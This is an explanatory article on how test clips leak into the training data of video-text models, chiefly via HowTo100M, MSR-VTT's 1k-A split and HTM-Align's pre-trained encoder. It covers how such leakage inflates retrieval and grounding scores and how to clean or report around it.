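# Held-out evaluation sets for video-text models, and how leaked clips distort reported results

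## How are video-text models trained and tested?

A video-text model is trained on video together with language, such as captions, transcribed speech, or questions and answers. People use these models to search video collections by typing a sentence, to write captions, and to answer questions about a recording. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are collections of short clips with human-written descriptions, or with questions and their correct answers.

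A benchmark score is valid only if the test clips were not used in training, so researchers keep those clips apart as a held-out set. But developers collect much of their training footage from the same websites that benchmark builders use, and test clips end up in the training data. This is called leakage or contamination.

### Training on cheap video, then on careful captions

Developers have usually trained these models in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large collection of videos with rough, cheap text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a small, human-annotated collection, normally the training part of the benchmark used to test the model.

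Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019), in *HowTo100M*, collected data for the first stage of training without writing any captions. They searched YouTube for instructional videos on about 23,000 tasks and kept 1.22 million videos with English subtitles, some typed by people and the rest generated by software. Each line of subtitles became the caption for a clip of the few seconds in which it was spoken. An average video runs 6.5 minutes and yielded about 110 clips of 4 seconds each, for a total of 136 million. But speakers often talk about things that aren't on screen, such as when they ask viewers to subscribe or describe a step before they do it. When the team checked 400 random pairs, only 51% of the clips showed at least one object or action that the caption mentioned.

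Pre-training on rough text still improves results. The team tested its model on MSR-VTT, a widely used benchmark of general YouTube clips with captions written by paid workers. Given a caption and 1,000 candidate clips, the model ranked the right clip first 7.5% of the time after pre-training alone, 12.1% after training on MSR-VTT alone, and 14.9% after both.

Newer video-text models build on existing ones. *Understanding the Performance Plateau in Text-to-Video Retrieval* (Pegia, Stefanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 77 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that many recent methods build on CLIP, which OpenAI pre-trained on images and their captions. *MVEB* (El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 public models "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning them. The largest family was multimodal large language models, which accept pictures or video as well as text, with an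 extra training stage for matching. Models also use more training sources than before. The model in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) learned from 175, and public video collections often reuse one another's recordings.

Because of that reuse, it is important to distinguish source videos from clips. A source video is the full original recording, usually one upload with one identifier, and a clip is a segment cut from it. MSR-VTT's 10,000 clips come from 7,180 YouTube videos, and the roughly 118,000 clips in LSMDC, a benchmark of film scenes, come from 202 films. Clips from one source video tend to share a room, a face and a camera angle. Miech and colleagues therefore took half of the wrong captions used in training for each clip from elsewhere in the same video, so that their model could not find the right caption just by recognising the kitchen. This raised their retrieval score on cooking videos by more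 than a third.

### How a sentence finds a clip

The first of the two main tests is text-to-video retrieval: given a written description, find the clip that it describes. Most systems do this with a shared embedding. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers (a vector), another turns each sentence into a vector of the same length, and training pulls matching pairs together. For a clip $V$ with vector $v$ and a caption $C$ with vector $c$, the system scores the match by cosine similarity:

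$$s(V,C) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\|v\|\,\|c\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Miech and colleagues trained with a penalty of $\max(0,\ 0.1 + s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}})$, which is zero when the right pair scores at least 0.1 higher than the wrong one.

*MDMMT* (Dzabraev, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2021) explains that the practical advantage of using separate networks for text and video is speed. A search system can compute every clip's vector in advance, so a new query requires only one pass through the text network and a round of cosine comparisons. Feeding the query and video into one network together gives that network more information, but it has to process every clip again for every query.

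The system then ranks the clips by score. Recall at k, or R@k, is the percentage of queries for which the right clip lands among the top k. With $N$ queries, and $r(q_i)$ for the rank of the right clip for query $i$, the formula as given in *AirVT-15k* (2026), a dataset of drone footage, is

$$R@k = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r(q_i)\le k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

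Take five clips, A to E, and one query for each. The similarity scores below are invented, with the right clip's score in bold.

| Query | A | B | C | D | E | Rank of right clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man slices an onion | **0.71** | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 |
| A woman fries onions | 0.66 | **0.61** | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2 |
| A dog catches a frisbee | 0.08 | 0.07 | **0.64** | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1 |
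| A boy kicks a ball in a park | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.47 | **0.42** | 0.20 | 2 |
| A band plays on a stage | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | **0.69** | 1 |

The right clip ranks first for three of the five queries, so R@1 is 60%. R@5 is necessarily 100% because there are only five clips to rank.

Suppose the pool gains five more cooking clips while the model and the queries stay the same. One new clip scores 0.74 for the slicing query, which pushes clip A down to second place. Four of the new clips score between 0.62 and 0.65 for the frying query, which pushes clip B from second to sixth. The other three queries have nothing to do with cooking, so their correct clips keep their ranks. R@1 is now 40% and R@5 is 80%. Adding a candidate can never raise the correct clip's rank, so for a fixed model and fixed queries, R@k can only fall or stay the same as the pool grows. The R@1 from random guessing also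 falls, from 0.1% with 1,000 candidates to about 0.03% with 3,500.

Enlarging the candidate pool greatly lowers R@1 on real benchmarks. *Generative Recall, Dense Reranking* (2026) tests existing models on MSR-VTT with 1,000 candidates and then with 10,000. R@1 fell from 44.5% to 10.8% for CLIP4Clip, a retrieval model built on CLIP, and from 45.9% to 24.4% for the larger InternVideo2-1B. On LSMDC, InternVideo2-1B fell from 25.1% to 5.7% when the pool grew from 1,000 candidates to 102,055. The extra candidates were training clips, which makes them unusually likely to outrank the correct clip, so pool size may not account for the whole drop. Even so, R@1 figures from pools of different sizes are a poor guide to which model is better.

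R@k counts a clip as correct only if the benchmark pairs it with the sentence. If another clip in the pool also shows a woman frying onions, returning it first instead of clip B is a miss.

### Multiple-choice questions

The other main test is multiple-choice video question answering. The model receives a clip, a question such as "What does the man do after he puts down the knife?" and a short list of possible answers, and must pick the correct one. The score is accuracy. El Assadi and colleagues treat the task as a small retrieval problem whose only candidates are that question's answer options. Adding questions to the benchmark therefore doesn't make each one harder, whereas enlarging the candidate pool does make retrieval harder. Random guessing also scores much higher than it does in retrieval, at 25% with four options.

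### What a test score estimates

Nobody cares much how a model does on 1,000 particular YouTube clips. The score matters as an estimate of how the model would do on new clips of the same kind. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes, puts this precisely. Let $L(y, f(x))$ be the error when model $f$ receives input $x$ and the right answer is $y$. The quantity of interest is the average of $L$ over all the future cases that the model might meet. No one can compute that, but the average over $M$ test examples,

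$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(y_m, f(x_m)),$$

is an unbiased estimate of it, too high on some test sets and too low on others but correct on average. This requires the test examples to come from the same distribution as the future cases. The notes call that a big assumption and usually a wrong one, since the world changes.

It also requires that the test examples were not used to choose $f$. Training searches for settings that make the error small on the training examples, so a small error on those examples is expected. The Edinburgh notes give the example of fitting a straight line and a constant to pure random noise. The line never does worse than the constant on the data used for fitting, and almost always does slightly better, although there is nothing to learn. A video-text model has far more adjustable numbers than a line. If a test clip and its caption are in the training data, the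 model can store that pairing and score a hit that is no evidence of how it would do on a new clip.

This is why builders divide a dataset into parts. They fit the model on the training part, choose between versions of it on the validation part, and use the test part for the final measurement. The validation part is needed because picking the version with the best test score is itself a mild way of fitting to the test. AirVT-15k divides its 15,504 videos 8:1:1 and keeps all ten descriptions of a video in the same part. According to the Edinburgh notes, there is no real justification for any fixed percentages.

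According to statistical theory, researchers should restrict access to test data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that they instead put it on the internet, and that benchmarks still worked surprisingly well. Exact scores rarely carried over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of models often did. Training on web data threatens the ranking too, because a worse model may rank higher simply by being better prepared for the test, and outsiders do not know which test items each model was trained on.

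Even a small amount of leakage can distort reported results. Pegia and colleagues found that yearly gains in text-to-video retrieval have shrunk to less than 1%. On a test with 1,000 queries, ten queries make up one percentage point, so a dozen leaked clips that turn misses into hits could outweigh a year of real improvement. Ordinary sampling error is of a similar size (around 1.6 points either way for a score near 45%), but it is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and a larger test set reduces it. Leakage mostly raises scores, and adding more clips from the same leaky source does not correct this.

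### Three dimensions of leakage

Test data can leak into training data in several ways, some worse than others. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) classifies these leaks along three dimensions. The paper is about still images, but its scheme applies easily to video.

- **What leaked.** In footage-only leakage the training data contain the test clip but not its test captions or answers. In full leakage they contain both.
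- **Where.** The overlap can lie within one dataset, between its own training and test parts, or between the test part of one dataset and a different dataset used for training.
- **How closely.** The training copy can be identical to the test item ("hard" leakage) or nearly identical ("soft" leakage).

Dzabraev and colleagues compared popular video datasets with one another, and three of their cases cover all of these possibilities. MSR-VTT's original test part has about 3,000 clips, and 147 of them come from YouTube videos that are also in HowTo100M. This is leakage between datasets, and of footage only, because HowTo100M supplies the speaker's words and not the captions used in the test. (A shared identifier proves that the upload is the same, not that the same seconds are in both. But HowTo100M takes a clip wherever there are subtitles, so overlap is likely.)

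Full leakage can occur within a single dataset when researchers divide it in more than one way, as they do with MSR-VTT. The original division has 7,000 training clips and 3,000 test clips. A later one, called 1k-A, keeps 1,000 of those test clips for testing and moves the other 2,000 into training. If a model is trained on the 1k-A training set and scored on the original test set, it has already been trained on 2,000 of the 3,000 test clips, along with their captions.

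Near-identical clips are harder to judge. Dzabraev and colleagues found pairs across MSR-VTT's training and test parts that were the same video with a different brightness, frame shape or logo, and few people would dispute that these are duplicates. They also found pairs of different recordings in which the same person does the same thing against the same background in different clothes, and they advise removing these from training too. That seems sensible, but a test is supposed to contain new clips of the same kind as the training clips, and there is no natural point at which a similar clip becomes a duplicate. Ramos and colleagues used cut-offs on the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings, counting 0.98 and above as identical and 0.95 up to 0.98 as nearly identical. They chose high cut-offs to avoid false alarms, and accept that they miss some altered copies.

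Repeats inside the training part alone are not leakage. HowTo100M probably contains videos that someone uploaded twice, and that does not invalidate any test.

Researchers who study text use a shorter definition. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, call a model contaminated when its training set and test set share any element. Taken literally, this would miss the clip with the changed logo, since the two files are different elements. The survey also describes a rival view, that overlap counts as contamination only if it improves the model's performance. This view is harder to apply, because anyone with both datasets can look for shared clips, but finding out whether those clips raised the score generally means retraining the model without them.

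## Why are particular annotated clips removed from the training data?

Developers remove test clips before training because that is much easier than working out afterwards how much a leaked clip raised a score. Annotated footage is also far scarcer than raw footage. In *HT-Step*, Afouras, Mavroudi and colleagues needed about 33,000 hours of work by professional annotators to label the steps in 20,000 cooking videos, all taken from the 1.22 million videos in HowTo100M. A developer can delete a few thousand videos from a collection of that size with little loss.

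Only the clips in the test are removed from the training data, not other clips on the same subject. A model that will be tested on pancake videos should still train on other pancake videos.

### What HowTo100M left out

HowTo100M is a good example of how overlap comes about. Miech and colleagues took task names from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, put "how to" in front of each one and searched YouTube. They considered the top 200 results for each task and dropped videos with fewer than 100 views or fewer than 100 words of speech. CrossTask, a benchmark of instructional videos, also began with WikiHow tasks and a YouTube search. Four people worked on both datasets. Two teams that type similar queries into the same search engine will get many of the same videos.

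The team tested its model on four benchmarks, and treated them differently:

| Benchmark | Source of its clips | What the team did about overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CrossTask | YouTube, searched by WikiHow task | Removed the test videos from training |
| YouCook2 | YouTube, 89 recipes | Removed the few validation videos that were also in HowTo100M |
| MSR-VTT | YouTube, 257 popular searches | Mentions no removal |
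| LSMDC | Films | Mentions no removal |

YouCook2's builders never published descriptions for the test videos, so researchers test models on the roughly 3,500 validation clips instead.

Leakage could have distorted results most on CrossTask. The model receives a video and the steps of a task, such as making pancakes or changing a tyre, and has to find when each step happens. People in these videos often name a step while they do it, and HowTo100M pairs their words with those seconds of footage. A model trained on the test videos would therefore have learned something close to the answers, even without annotators' labels. Miech and colleagues reported an average recall of 33.6%, compared with 22.4% for the best earlier method that did not use labelled step times and 31.6% for a model that did. Outperforming the model that used labels would not be impressive if the test videos had been in the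 training data.

There was also a case for removing MSR-VTT clips, though a weaker one. They cover subjects such as music and sport, so they should overlap less with how-to videos, but Dzabraev and colleagues later found some overlap. Miech and colleagues retrained their model on subsets of HowTo100M, from 15,000 videos up to the full collection, and scores on all four benchmarks kept rising. Larger subsets also contain more of the MSR-VTT test videos, so leakage may explain part of the rise on that benchmark. But scores also rose on LSMDC, which uses film scenes, and shared YouTube videos are unlikely to explain that improvement, so most of the gain was probably real.

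### Why re-uploads get through

Many videos appeared under more than one task, so the team removed duplicates by YouTube ID, which is unique to each upload. They accepted that some duplicates would remain, because people re-upload videos or post edited versions, and wrote that this was "not a concern at our scale".

That holds for repeats within the training data, but not for copies of test videos. Miech and colleagues don't describe how they matched the test videos against their own collection, but comparing identifiers is the obvious way. Suppose a CrossTask test video has the identifier A, and someone else trims the introduction and posts the rest as B. A program that deletes A from the training list will leave B in. The model then trains on footage and narration from the test video.

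A larger training collection is more likely to include a copy of any given test video. To catch such a copy, a developer has to compare the footage itself.

### HTM-Align: 80 videos held out of 370,000

Miech and colleagues removed videos that other people had already annotated. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, instead picked videos from a training collection and then annotated them. They wanted a model that could determine whether a narrated sentence matches anything on screen, and if so, when.

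HTM-370K is the subset of HowTo100M that contains its food and entertaining videos, about 370,000 in all. HTM-Align is a held-out set of 80 videos chosen at random from that subset. They last between 2 and 16 minutes each, and ten hours in total. For each sentence of narration, annotators decided whether the picture showed what the speaker was talking about and, if so, marked when that began and ended. Only 30% of the sentences matched anything in the picture, and only 15% matched it at the time the speaker said them.

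Random selection is a real strength here, because it means that the test videos come from the same distribution as the training videos.

The main score is again R@1, but it means something different here than in retrieval. The model receives a sentence that matches the picture and chooses the one moment in the video that fits it best. The model scores a hit if that moment falls within the stretch the annotators marked.

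The baseline, MIL-NCE, scored 31.3%. It is a 2020 model by several of the people who made HowTo100M, and it processes at most 3.2 seconds of video at a time. Han and colleagues' first model, which processes 64 seconds at a time, scored 45.8%. Their best model scored 49.4% after further training, in which two networks corrected the timing of a sentence when their estimates of where it belonged roughly matched.

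Mavroudi, Afouras and Torresani (2023) later reached 66.5% in *Learning to Ground Instructional Articles in Videos through Narrations*. They note in the supplement that the earlier 49.4% came from an easier set-up, in which the model had to consider, for each minute of video, only the sentences spoken within a three-minute window around it. Their own model had to search the whole video.

Han and colleagues' description of the test set contains an arithmetical slip. They report that they examined 49K sentences and aligned 13K of them, and also that a video has 61 sentences on average, of which 17 are aligned. But

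$$80 \times 61 = 4{,}880 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 80 \times 17 = 1{,}360,$$

so the totals are about ten times too large for the averages. The averages are much more believable. For 49,000 sentences to fit into ten hours, people would have to speak more than one sentence per second without stopping. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video*, give a figure of around 100 sentences per video for the same benchmark, which would still make only about 8,000. The likeliest explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

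The slip affects how far the scores can be trusted. With about 1,360 sentences, sampling error is around 1.4 points either way, and probably more, because sentences from the same video tend to be similarly easy or hard. The jump from 31.3% to 45.8% is far too large to be noise, but the rise from 45.8% to 49.4% is less certain.

### Leakage through a pre-trained encoder

HTM-Align has a weak point that comes from the video encoder, not from how carefully Han and colleagues held out the 80 videos. The encoder is a separate network that turns each second of footage into a list of 1,024 numbers, and their model learns from these lists instead of raw video. Han and colleagues took the encoder from MIL-NCE and kept it "frozen", meaning that they did not train it any further.

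The MIL-NCE team trained that encoder on HowTo100M two years before HTM-Align existed. Since the 80 videos come from HowTo100M, the encoder may well have been trained on them and their narration, and holding them out of later training would not undo that.

The sentences in the test are the narration with minor changes, so the encoder may have trained on both the footage and the sentence of a test item. It can't have learned from the hand-made labels, which record whether and when the two match, because those labels didn't exist yet. This is still footage-only leakage, but a rather bad case of it.

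Knowing when the speaker said a sentence is a strong clue in this test. If 30% of sentences match the picture and 15% match it at the time of speaking, a model that always pointed to the moment of speaking would be right for about half of the matching sentences. Li and colleagues' check of ten videos would put that share closer to three-quarters. Mavroudi and colleagues found that giving the sentence order to a version of Han and colleagues' model raised its score from 47.1% to 63.0%. An encoder that retained even a rough association between certain words and certain footage might therefore do better on HTM-Align than on new videos.

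The encoder may have retained nothing specific about the 80 videos, because they are only about one in 15,000 of those in HowTo100M and the network's size is limited. Han and colleagues did not test this directly by retraining the encoder without the 80 videos and comparing the scores.

Indirect evidence makes a large effect from exposure to the test videos less likely, but it can't rule out an effect of a few points. Li and colleagues tried three encoders with the same model on top. The one trained on HowTo100M scored 59.5% on HTM-Align, CLIP scored 58.7%, and a newer video encoder called InternVideo scored 70.0%. CLIP was trained on still images, not HowTo100M narration. If exposure to the test videos raised scores substantially, the HowTo100M encoder should have beaten CLIP by more than 0.8 points. However, Li and colleagues used a large version of CLIP, and its general quality may have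 made up for a disadvantage.

The problem also affects some comparisons more than others. Han and colleagues' models and the MIL-NCE baseline share the encoder, so any advantage from it should raise both the 31.3% and the 49.4%, and most of the gap between them remains valid. The comparison with CLIP, which scored 16.8% in the same experiment, is less reliable, and so is 49.4% as an estimate for videos outside HowTo100M.

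HT-Step may have the same weakness. It includes a test set of 1,000 videos showing 32 activities that do not occur in its labelled training set. But the test videos come from HowTo100M, and several of the models that Afouras and colleagues tested use the encoder trained on it. That encoder was therefore probably trained on these activities, even though the part of the model that learns from the labels was not.

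### Do later datasets leave out the same 80 videos?

Researchers have since built several new training sets from HowTo100M, mostly by improving its text. An exclusion works only if it is repeated in each of these sets, but the papers that introduce them rarely mention exclusions.

- **HTM-AA** is an automatically aligned version of HowTo100M, made with Han and colleagues' own model. Their paper does not make clear whether it leaves out the 80 videos.
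- **HowToCaption** is the work of Shvetsova, Kukleva and colleagues (2023), in *HowToCaption*, who had a language model rewrite the subtitles as captions. They applied the method to all 1.2 million videos and mention no exclusion of the 80.
- **HowToStep** is Li and colleagues' dataset of written steps with estimated times, made from HTM-370K. They call the 80 videos a held-out test set and report a score of 71.6% on it, but do not state that HowToStep omits them.

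Mavroudi and colleagues also trained on the roughly 370,000 videos and don't mention removing any. They did make sure that the 600 validation videos they used to choose the model's settings included none from HTM-Align, which would have meant tuning the model on its test data.

None of this shows that the 80 videos are in the training sets, because a team may have removed them without reporting it. The published totals are rounded, so they wouldn't show the removal of 80 videos from 370,000, which is only 0.02%. Comparing the identifiers of the 80 videos with those in a training set would settle the question in minutes, at least for the original uploads.

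Checking for test videos in the training data matters more when the training text is better. Shvetsova and colleagues showed 30 people a mixture of captions and asked which ones a human had written. By majority vote, the participants picked 15% of the original subtitles, 50% of the HowToCaption captions and 90% of the human-written captions. If a test video from a captioning benchmark stays in HowToCaption, the model trains on it with text that resembles the benchmark's own captions, which is much closer to full leakage than training on it with the original subtitles. HowToStep raises the same concern for HTM-Align, since it estimates a time for each step, which is close to what models must predict on that benchmark.

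### Cleaning the training set or the test set

Removing the clips from training is the better choice whenever it is possible, because every model can then be evaluated on the same full test set and new scores remain comparable with old ones. But this only works if the developer knows about the test before training begins. The MIL-NCE team could not have known to exclude the HTM-Align videos from their encoder's training data, because nobody had chosen them for the test yet.

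Removing leaked clips from the test works for existing models, provided that somebody knows what they trained on. A smaller test gives noisier scores, and two models are comparable only if both face the same reduced test. In retrieval, taking clips out of the candidate pool also makes the remaining queries easier, so it is better to drop only the queries for the leaked clips and keep the clips in the pool as wrong answers. Removal may also change what the test covers. The MSR-VTT clips that overlap with HowTo100M are likely to be how-to videos with someone talking, and a test without them has less cooking in it. HTM-Align cannot be cleaned this way for a model that trained on all of HowTo100M, because every HTM-Align video comes from that collection and none would be left.

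A developer can also report both scores, one on the full test and one on the clean part. This is more informative than either score alone, but the difference between them is easy to misread. Take an invented test of 1,000 queries, 50 of them for leaked clips. A model finds the right clip for 40% of the clean queries and 80% of the leaked ones:

$$\frac{0.40 \times 950 + 0.80 \times 50}{1000} = 42\%.$$

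The full score is 42% and the clean score is 40%, but the two-point difference may not all come from leakage. Suppose a similar model that never trained on any of these clips also scores 40% on the clean queries, but scores 60% on the other 50 because those clips happen to be easy. Its full score is 41%, so leakage added only one point to the first model's score. We couldn't tell this without the second model.

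For a new model, the sensible course is to remove the test videos before training, as Miech and colleagues did for CrossTask, and to publish the videos' identifiers so that people who build on the dataset can remove them too. For an existing model, or one that includes someone else's encoder, the best a developer can usually do is report both scores, ideally alongside those of a model that never trained on the leaked clips.

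## What happens when clips from one video fall in both training and test sets?

The test becomes easier than it should be. Two clips from the same talent show usually share a stage and a panel of judges, and their captions tend to use the same words. Training on one clip therefore makes the other easier for a model, even if the model never trained on the test clip. In the most popular version of MSR-VTT, more than a third of the test clips come from YouTube videos that also supplied training clips.

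### How MSR-VTT's sibling clips were separated

*MSR-VTT* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2016) contains 10,000 clips from the results of 257 popular searches. Each clip lasts about 10 to 32 seconds and has 20 captions.

The official split has 6,513 training clips, 497 validation clips and 2,990 test clips. According to Dzabraev and colleagues, clips from the same source video never appear in both the training and test sets, and neither do clips from the same search query. Separating the queries makes the test fairly demanding, because the test covers topics whose search results supplied no training clips.

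The 1k-A test dates from 2018, when the developers of a retrieval model called JSFusion drew 1,000 clips at random from the official test part and used one caption for each. It did no harm by itself. Yang, Bisk and Gao (2021), in *TACo*, explain that some teams, including the one behind HowTo100M, tested on 1,000 clips from the official test part but still trained on the official training part. Others, including the developers of a 2020 model called MMT, trained on everything except the 1,000 test clips:

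$$6{,}513 + 497 + 1{,}990 = 9{,}000.$$

The problem comes from the 1,990 clips left over from the official test set. Suppose video V, a talent show, yielded three clips, and video W, a car review, yielded two.

| Split | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Official | W1, W2 | V1, V2, V3 |
| 1k-A with 9,000 training clips | W1, W2, V2, V3 | V1 |

In the second row, the model trains on V2 and V3 with their 40 captions. It can learn to associate this stage with words such as "judges" and "contestant". When the query for V1 mentions judges, the model can use that association to rank V1 highly, and few of the other 999 candidates will show that stage.

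The larger training set also breaks the rule about search queries. Each query supplied about 39 clips on average, so drawing a third of the test part at random leaves roughly 26 clips per query for training. Most of these clips come from different videos, which makes the problem less serious, but 1k-A no longer tests a model on unfamiliar topics.

Another split, 1k-B, has a different set of 1,000 test clips and about 6,500 training clips. Dzabraev and colleagues write that these test clips also come from the official test part, but their own counts contradict this. They report that 104 of the test clips share a YouTube identifier with an official training clip, which the official split doesn't allow for clips in its test part.

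### How many test clips have a sibling in training?

Dzabraev and colleagues compared the YouTube identifiers on the two sides of each split:

| Split | Test clips with a sibling in training | Training clips with a sibling in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1k-A | 372 of 1,000 | 415 of about 9,000 |
| 1k-B | 380 of 1,000 | 407 of about 6,500 |
| Official | 0 of 2,990 | 0 of 6,513 |

All 415 siblings in the 1k-A training set are among the 1,990 leftover test clips, because the official training part shares no identifiers with the 1k-A test. So about a fifth of the leftover clips cause the overlap.

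Dzabraev and colleagues point out in the published version of their paper that the paired clips may not overlap in time. If they don't, this is milder than footage-only leakage, because the model has trained on the same people in the same place but on different seconds of the recording. However, the training clips have careful human captions in the same style as the test captions, and these are more useful to a model than HowTo100M's subtitles would be.

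### Retraining MMT without the siblings

To find out how much this matters, Dzabraev and colleagues retrained the Multi-Modal Transformer (MMT). It combines the outputs of seven pre-trained networks, which handle motion, general appearance, scenes, faces, on-screen text, speech and other sound.

They trained it on each split in three ways. First they used the full training set. Then they removed every training clip that shared an identifier with a test clip. Finally they also removed near-duplicates, which they found by comparing footage automatically and checking the most likely pairs by eye. They did not change the test clips, so the scores within each column below come from the same queries and candidate pool.

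| Training part | 1k-A | 1k-B | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 54.8 ± 0.5 | 51.1 ± 0.9 | 31.1 ± 0.1 |
| Cleaned by identifier | 50.7 ± 0.9 | 46.1 ± 0.1 | 31.1 ± 0.1 |
| Cleaned by identifier and manual review | 49.4 ± 0.5 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 30.2 ± 0.4 |

The paper does not label the measure in this table, but it is almost certainly R@5. *Deep Learning for Video-Text Retrieval* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists MMT's scores on 1k-A as 24.6% for R@1, 54.0% for R@5 and 67.1% for R@10, and only the R@5 score is close to 54.8. The table's ± figures are presumably the spread over repeated training runs, as they are elsewhere in the paper.

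Removing the sibling clips lowered the score by 4.1 points on 1k-A and 5.0 on 1k-B, both several times larger than the spread between runs. The score on the official split did not change because it had no siblings to remove.

Manual review lowered the 1k-A score by another 1.3 points and made no clear difference on 1k-B. But Dzabraev and colleagues had only searched for near-duplicates across the official split, and never compared the footage of the 1,000 test clips in 1k-A with that of the 1,990 leftover clips. Re-uploads under a different identifier could still be in the training set, so even 49.4% may be slightly too high.

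An average over 1,000 queries also hides how much the siblings help where they exist. A loss of 4.1 points is 41 queries. If the whole loss fell on the 372 test clips with siblings, then the drop for those clips was

$$\frac{41}{372} \approx 11 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation gives 13 points for 1k-B, which is a substantial advantage but much smaller than the model would have if it had memorised the answers.

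The official split allows a rough comparison with near-duplicates. Manual review of that split found 114 test clips with a near-duplicate in training, and removing the training copies lowered the score by 0.9 points. That is about 27 of the 2,990 test clips, or 24 points on the 114 if the whole loss fell on them. A near-duplicate may therefore help about twice as much as a sibling. However, the 0.9-point loss has a spread of 0.4, so the 24 could easily be 14 or 34.

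### Could the loss come from having less data?

Cleaning 1k-A by identifier removes 415 of about 9,000 training clips, or 4.6%. Models generally get worse with less data, so the smaller training set could explain some of the drop in score. Dzabraev and colleagues did not check this by removing 415 clips at random instead and measuring how far the score fell.

The manual review of the official split gives a crude estimate of the harm from having less training data. Removing 223 training clips, or 3.4%, lowered the score by 0.9 points, about 3% of its value. At that rate, removing 4.6% of the clips would lower the 1k-A score by about 2 points. This probably overestimates the harm from having less data, because the 223 clips were near-duplicates of test clips or siblings of those near-duplicates, so part of the 0.9-point drop must come from losing the help they gave on the test. I think the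 siblings account for at least half of the 4.1 points and quite possibly most of them.

Even removing clips at random would be an imperfect control, because the 415 siblings cover the same topics as the test clips, and removing them also removes legitimate training data on those topics. A better control would remove 415 other training clips that come from the same search queries but have no sibling in the test set.

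Most of the gap between 54.8% on 1k-A and 31.1% on the official split comes from the candidate pool, which is three times as large in the official test, and not from leakage. Dzabraev and colleagues report scores for CLIP without training on MSR-VTT, using a single frame from the middle of each clip. Its R@5 was 44.3% on 1k-A and 31.8% on the official test, a gap of 12.5 points that can't come from related clips in MSR-VTT's training set. For MMT, the gap after cleaning by identifier was 19.6 points. The difference between the two gaps may come from 1k-A's larger training set and more familiar topics.

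The official pool is also more confusing, because V2 and V3 stay in it as wrong answers to the query for V1. The random draw had about a two-in-three chance of separating a test clip from its sibling if it had only one, and was almost certain to put at least one sibling in the training set if the clip had many. Since 37% of the 1k-A clips have a sibling in training, between 37% and 56% of the official test clips should have a sibling in the official test pool.

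### CLIP4Clip with 7,000 and 9,000 training clips

MMT is an old model, and most recent ones start from CLIP. In *CLIP4Clip*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested one of the first CLIP-based models on the same 1,000 clips, once after training it on about 7,000 clips and once after training it on 9,000. They tried four ways of comparing a clip's frames with a sentence. The simplest averages the frame vectors, two others first process the frames in order, and the last feeds the frames and sentence into one network together.

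| Version of CLIP4Clip | R@1, 7,000 clips | R@1, 9,000 clips | R@5, 7,000 clips | R@5, 9,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of frames | 42.1 | 43.1 | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| Frames in order (LSTM) | 41.7 | 42.5 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Frames in order (transformer) | 42.0 | 44.5 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Frames and sentence together | 37.8 | 40.2 | 68.4 | 71.5 |

R@1 rose for all four versions, by between 0.8 and 2.5 points. R@5 rose by 2.0 to 3.1 points for three of them and fell by 1.5 points for the simplest.

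These numbers can't separate leakage from the benefit of more data, because the extra clips and the siblings were added together. Luo and colleagues think the more complex versions gained because they have more settings to learn and therefore need more examples. That's plausible, but a network with more adjustable settings may also be better at learning what a particular talent show looks like, which would produce the same pattern. Training on the 9,000 clips minus the 415 siblings would distinguish the two explanations.

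The table suggests that siblings help CLIP4Clip less than they helped MMT. If they were worth 4 points of R@5 here too, the larger training set should have added at least 4 points, unless the other extra clips did some harm, but it added at most 3.1. These seem to be single training runs, and sampling error on 1,000 queries is about 1.4 points, so I wouldn't rely on this too heavily. The reason may be that CLIP has already learned from many captioned images what a stage or a judge looks like, whereas MMT had to learn how words relate to its video networks' outputs mostly from MSR-VTT itself. Subtracting 4 points from a 2026 model's score is therefore not a sound way to correct for siblings.

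### Splitting by group instead of by clip

Dataset builders knew how to avoid this problem before MSR-VTT existed. For *UCF101*, Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) collected 13,320 short YouTube clips of 101 human actions, such as archery and knitting. They divided the clips of each action into 25 groups of four to seven clips that share something, such as the background or the actors. They recommended testing on one group and training on the other 24, and repeating this until each group had been the test set once.

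According to the *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016), UCF101 also has three recommended splits, each with 18 groups for training and 7 for testing. Using these splits requires fewer training runs, and no group appears in both the training and test sets of a split.

The group number is part of every file name: "v_ApplyEyeMakeup_g03_c04" is the fourth clip in the third group for applying eye make-up. Anyone who makes a new split can therefore keep the groups whole without looking anything up. Grouping by shared features could also catch the same person in the same room in two different uploads, which matching identifiers would miss. (Soomro and colleagues don't say that each group comes from a single source video, so it may not catch every pair of siblings.)

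Luo and colleagues note that LSMDC, the benchmark of film scenes, similarly takes its 1,000 test clips from films that aren't used for training or validation.

### Which split do researchers use now?

Papers that use MSR-VTT mostly test on the 1k-A split, and often train on the 9,000-clip set. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) describes 1k-A as the most widely adopted MSR-VTT protocol. *VidVec* (2026) and *Delving Deeper* (2026) call it the standard test split, and *DREAM* (2026) uses it too. *Text-Video Retrieval With Global-Local Contrastive Consistency Learning* (2026) and *EagleNet* (2026) specify 9,000 clips for training and 1,000 for testing.

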